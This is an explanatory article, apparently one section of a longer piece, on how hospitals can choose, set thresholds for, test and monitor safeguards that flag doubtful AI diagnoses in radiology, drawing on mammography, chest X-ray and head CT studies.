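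However, the system decided which patients to refer using only the estimated probability of a rare condition. It would therefore accept a photograph that clearly showed one of two common conditions, even if it was unclear which. A better score from the same network would be the highest probability it gives to any of the 26 common conditions. Because the network also has classes for rare conditions, these 26 probabilities do not have to add up to one, and the highest is low both when the diagnosis is ambiguous and when the condition is probably rare. Referring patients with a low score would take account of both, but the researchers did not report testing this.

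## How should a clinic choose, set and test a safeguard?

Before choosing a safeguard, a hospital has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, how many cases its radiologists can re-read and what they will do when the safeguard flags a case. It can't decide any of these from a benchmark score, even a good one.

### One missed cancer against many false alarms

Most benchmarks give every error the same weight. Suppose a model reads 10,000 mammograms, 60 of which show cancer. It misses 12 of the cancers and raises 600 false alarms. Radiologists have time to re-read 1,000 mammograms, and they correct every error in those they re-read. Safeguards A and B select different mammograms for them to re-read.

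| | Missed cancers left | False alarms left | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 10 | 202 | 212 |
| Safeguard B | 3 | 400 | 403 |

If all errors count equally, A is much better. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 1,202 false alarms with A and 700 with B. B is the better choice if the hospital considers a missed cancer worse than about 28 false alarms.

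The harm also depends on what happens after the error. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, asks purchasers to consider how likely staff are to notice each error and correct it, and what happens to the patient if they don't. If a program only moves suspicious head scans up the queue, a missed haemorrhage delays the reading, but a radiologist still looks at the scan. If a program issues normal reports by itself, the same miss could send the patient home. The second use needs a stricter safeguard, even if the model is the same.

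### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a safeguard flags 80% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as the model's error rate falls.

| Model's error rate | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The safeguard separates errors from correct predictions equally well in all three rows, so its failure AUROC could be the same. But with the most accurate model, radiologists see about 12 needless flags for each useful one and may start to ignore the flags. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, a review, warns that interruptions such as AI alerts lead clinicians to find workarounds and make errors.

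The model's own alarms are also more likely to be false when the disease is rare. The societies suggest using a detector for collapsed lung only on inpatients, who have the condition more often. A test can overstate the share of alarms that are right if the disease is more common among the test patients than in the clinic. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) warns that its own figure may have been inflated because 62.7% of its patients had a haemorrhage.

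### Setting a threshold, and why it slips

A hospital can set the confidence threshold from a referral budget or a target risk. For a budget of 15%, it runs the safeguard on recent cases, with or without diagnoses, and sets the threshold so that 15% of them score below it.

Setting a threshold for a target risk requires labelled past cases. The hospital ranks them by confidence and looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases within the limit. It also has to allow for chance. If 12 of 400 accepted predictions are wrong, the measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.8%, so the threshold only just meets a 5% limit. If 20 are wrong, the measured rate is exactly 5%, but the true rate could be about 7%.

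Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm that makes this allowance. It accepts as many cases as possible subject to the condition:

P(error rate among accepted cases > target) < δ

A smaller δ makes the threshold more cautious. In their experiment with corrupted photographs, the limit failed first at the less cautious settings.

A threshold can also become less reliable when only the mix of patients changes and no image is damaged. Suppose a safeguard accepts 90% of X-rays from routine patients, with a 2% error rate among those accepted. It accepts 50% of X-rays from intensive care, with a 12% error rate.

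| Mix of patients | Cases referred | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% routine, 10% intensive care | 14% | 2.6% |
| 50% routine, 50% intensive care | 30% | 5.6% |

The threshold met both the 15% referral budget and the 5% risk limit before the change, but meets neither afterwards. The hospital will soon notice the extra referrals and can return to its budget by lowering the threshold, but it would then accept more doubtful predictions and the error rate would rise further. To measure that rate, the hospital needs diagnoses for a sample of accepted cases, because estimates without labels rely on assumptions about what has changed.

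### Two thresholds in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a referral system that uses the model's own output for failure detection, on mammograms from the German screening programme. The software scores each examination between 0 and 1. Scores below the lower threshold count as confidently normal, and scores above the upper threshold as confidently suspicious. The radiologist decides the cases in between without seeing the software's output.

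The researchers set the thresholds using examinations from six screening sites and tested them on 82,851 examinations from two other sites, including 2,793 with cancer. The table shows three of the 16 pairs of thresholds they tried.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Normal examinations cleared | Examinations triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
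| Both, fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the cases where it was confident, so the two together could do better than either alone. The choice between the last two rows depends on how much harm a missed cancer does. With 60 cancers in 10,000 women, the last setting finds about two more cancers than the main one and raises about 330 more false alarms, or roughly 160 for each extra cancer. German screening has a second reader and a consensus meeting, which would stop many of those false alarms from reaching patients.

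These results come from a simulation that assumed the radiologist would accept every confident suggestion, including the wrong ones. The test also included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so it could not measure how the system handles cancers that both original readers missed. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

### What happened when radiologists used it

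*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the software in routine use. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software labelled some examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had classified as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

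After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using it. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and the adjustment may not have removed every effect of that choice. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

The alerts appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Among the 154,891 examinations that the software had labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers that a hospital would have missed if it had stopped reading those examinations.

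PRAIM measured cancers found and women recalled, but not survival or cancers that appeared between screenings. A randomised Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, did count cancers that appeared between screenings. They were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain the difference. Both studies evaluated AI-supported reading as a whole, so neither shows how a separate failure detector or out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would affect patients.

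### Referring cases only when a clinician would do better

Referring a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician is more likely than the model to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that applies this principle. It learns from past cases for which the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis are known. For each range of scores, it compares how often the model and the clinician were right, then refers new cases in the ranges where the clinician did better. It doesn't need access to the model's internal workings.

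A setting determines how much weight CoDoC gives to finding disease and how much to clearing healthy patients. Suppose 45 of a hospital's past mammograms fall in a range of scores where the model always reports cancer, but only five of the women had it. Clinicians recognised four of the five cancers and cleared 30 of the 40 healthy women. Referring such cases to clinicians would miss one more cancer but avoid 30 false alarms, so whether CoDoC refers them depends on the setting.

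Referring the cases would lower the share of cancers found by 1.7 percentage points and raise the share of healthy women cleared by 0.3 points. CoDoC should keep the model's answer if the two shares have equal weight, but refer the cases if the second has nine times the weight of the first. Equal weighting treats one missed cancer as equal to about 166 false alarms, because there are about 166 healthy women for every woman with cancer.

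Cancer is rare, so even a large dataset may contain few cancers at each score. The researchers trained CoDoC's referral rule on 12,169 British mammograms, only 243 of them with cancer. With so few, many thresholds can fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the results across neighbouring scores before it selects which cases to refer.

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The usual two readers, with a third opinion where needed, had found 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of the healthy women. When CoDoC referred cases to the same process, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, and examinations needed about 1.4 fewer human readings on average. Unlike the German simulation, this test included cancers that the original readers had missed. But no clinician used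 the system on a patient, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical.

In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial products. The researchers showed that no referral rule based on the other two products' confidence scores could have produced a significant improvement.

The approach has also worked for staging liver scarring on CT. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring. Combining them reduced the number of cases a radiologist had to assess by 74–92%.

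### Checking a haemorrhage detector from outside

Hospitals often cannot see a commercial model's features or probabilities, so Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five separate networks to find bleeding on head CT scans. Their monitor counts how many of the five agree with the commercial model's yes-or-no answer. It is a failure detector that needs only the scan and that answer.

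On 2,919 scans, the detector was wrong 592 times.

| Agreement with the detector | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Flagging every disagreement would catch 77% of the errors but refer 45% of the scans, and about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. The researchers therefore required stronger disagreement. They flagged a report of bleeding if at most two networks agreed with it, and a report of no bleeding only if none did.

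They then calculated the results for different rates of haemorrhage, assuming radiologists would correct every flagged error. For reports of bleeding, the improvement in accuracy exceeded the share of needless flags at every rate. For negative reports, this was true only when 30% of patients had a haemorrhage. At 5%, accuracy improved by 0.41% while 1.4% of cases had a needless flag, and the researchers concluded that flagging these reports brought no net benefit.

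That conclusion rests on weighting a needless review as heavily as a corrected error. If both percentages refer to all negative reports, the monitor would cause about 14 needless reviews and correct four missed haemorrhages per 1,000 negative reports, which many hospitals would accept.

Full agreement is a greater concern, because the researchers suggest that it should increase a radiologist's confidence, yet the detector was wrong in 8.5% of those cases. Most of these errors occurred because the bleeding was very faint or something else looked like blood. Building a monitor is also a lot of work. This one used 18,370 labelled training scans, and the benefit of adding more began to level off only after about 10,000.

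### Do readers act well on a flag?

Radiologists in PRAIM rejected about half of the alerts. Without later diagnoses for the women whose alerts were rejected, nobody can tell how often the radiologists were right.

Experiments described in the societies' statement show that people can trust software too much or too little. In one, even the most experienced mammogram readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. In another, doctors rated the same information about a chest X-ray as less reliable when they thought it came from AI. The way findings are displayed can also affect performance. Many radiologists preferred to see lung nodules marked on the image, but only a plain text display improved their performance. These experiments tested how people respond to an AI system's findings, not to a warning that a finding may be wrong.

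The absence of a flag can influence readers too. In PRAIM, readers spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. The shorter time may be appropriate, since most of those examinations were easy, but it could also mean that readers looked less carefully.

In PRAIM, the alert for a suspicious examination appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal, so the alert itself could not influence the first reading. A clinic using a failure detector could protect the first reading in a similar way by sending the cases it flags to a radiologist without the model's answer, since even a label such as "low confidence: no pneumonia" suggests an answer.

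### What professional bodies and regulators ask for

The societies' 2024 statement recommends measuring the performance of every model in clinical use at least once a year. It lists a shift in the incoming images and a new software version as reasons to measure sooner, and cites a breast-screening product whose recall rate changed so much after an update that its threshold had to be reset.

For continuous monitoring, the societies suggest comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report. This takes little extra work, but the report is not an independent standard if the radiologist saw the model's output first. If the radiologist accepts the model's mistakes, its performance will look perfect. The societies also recommend tracking scans that the software fails to process at all, because a safeguard cannot flag a case it never receives.

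In 2024, the societies knew of no specific regulatory requirement for manufacturers to monitor performance over time, but they noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected manufacturers to monitor real-world performance when they updated their products. The British regulator had also listed adverse incidents that manufacturers should report, such as software failing to identify signs of acute stroke. By 2025, according to Fang and colleagues, the FDA had proposed continuous monitoring after a product enters use. Requirements differ between countries and continue to change, so a hospital should check the current rules before it relies on a supplier's monitoring.

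### A trial run at two British hospital groups

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one service could monitor AI products at several hospitals. In a federated service, each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 past X-rays at one hospital group and 564 at another. They monitored the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers agreed with the products.

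To find unusual images, the service measured how far each X-ray's features lay from the average, using a form of Mahalanobis distance. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site. The paper reports that 90% of these had real quality problems, most often poor positioning, though its breakdown of the problems covers only 66 images, or 85%. The researchers set the threshold so that nearly a tenth of the images would exceed it, so the number of flags doesn't show how many X-rays were poor. They also didn't check whether the products had misread the flagged X-rays, so the result doesn't show whether the method detects failures.

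The outputs were mostly stable. The service gave four signals that a product had begun to report a finding more or less often than expected. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false signal, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts, so some of the four may be due to chance.

Eight readers then accepted or rejected the products' findings on 180 X-rays each, over ten sessions. Their agreement with the products did not change at the first site but increased at the second, from about 70% to a little over 80% according to the fitted model. This could mean that readers had become too trusting or that they had learned when the product was reliable. The study did not have the true diagnoses needed to distinguish between these explanations.

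The service worked technically, and results appeared on a dashboard in an average of 20 seconds. But the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers lost the image and output data from the second site before they could analyse them. A hospital that buys such a service should make sure records are kept long enough to investigate an incident. Some of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

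### What a local test should contain

A local test needs recent cases with reliable diagnoses, including cases that the safeguard accepted, because a hospital that checks only the flagged cases cannot count silent failures. Testing on consecutive patients gives realistic rates of flags and errors, but 1,000 consecutive mammograms would contain only about six cancers. The hospital can add known cancers from earlier years and then weight the results to match its normal mix of patients, as Leibig and colleagues did.

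The hospital should count missed disease and false alarms separately, both overall and for groups such as children, intensive care patients and people scanned on each machine. In a small group, even 59 correct readings in a row are compatible with a true error rate of 5%.

If the safeguard has one flag for doubtful predictions and another for unfamiliar images, the test should show what each adds. Here is an invented result for 1,000 scans:

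| Flag | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 26 |
| Doubtful prediction only | 90 | 38 |
| Unfamiliar image only | 52 | 6 |
| Both | 8 | 10 |

The doubtful-prediction flag catches 48 of the 80 errors by referring 146 scans. Adding the unfamiliar-image flag would catch six more errors by referring 58 more scans. The hospital should compare this with raising the confidence threshold until the first flag also refers 58 more scans. If that would catch 12 more errors, it is the better use of radiologists' time, unless the six errors are much more serious. The hospital may still want the unfamiliar-image flag to avoid using the model on kinds of patients it was never tested on.

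The two flags also need different responses, which the hospital should agree on before using the safeguard. For a doubtful prediction, a radiologist can read the scan without seeing the model's answer. For an unfamiliar image, a technician can first check that it shows the right body part, that the patient was positioned correctly and that the hospital has tested the scanner. If the image is sound but outside the tested conditions, a radiologist should read it without the model.

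When flags cluster on one scanner, an engineer should check the scanner and the hospital should measure the model's performance again. The societies recommend that the hospital decide in advance whom to notify and how the model will operate during the investigation. For example, the hospital could stop using the model on scans from that scanner until radiologists have checked a random sample of them.
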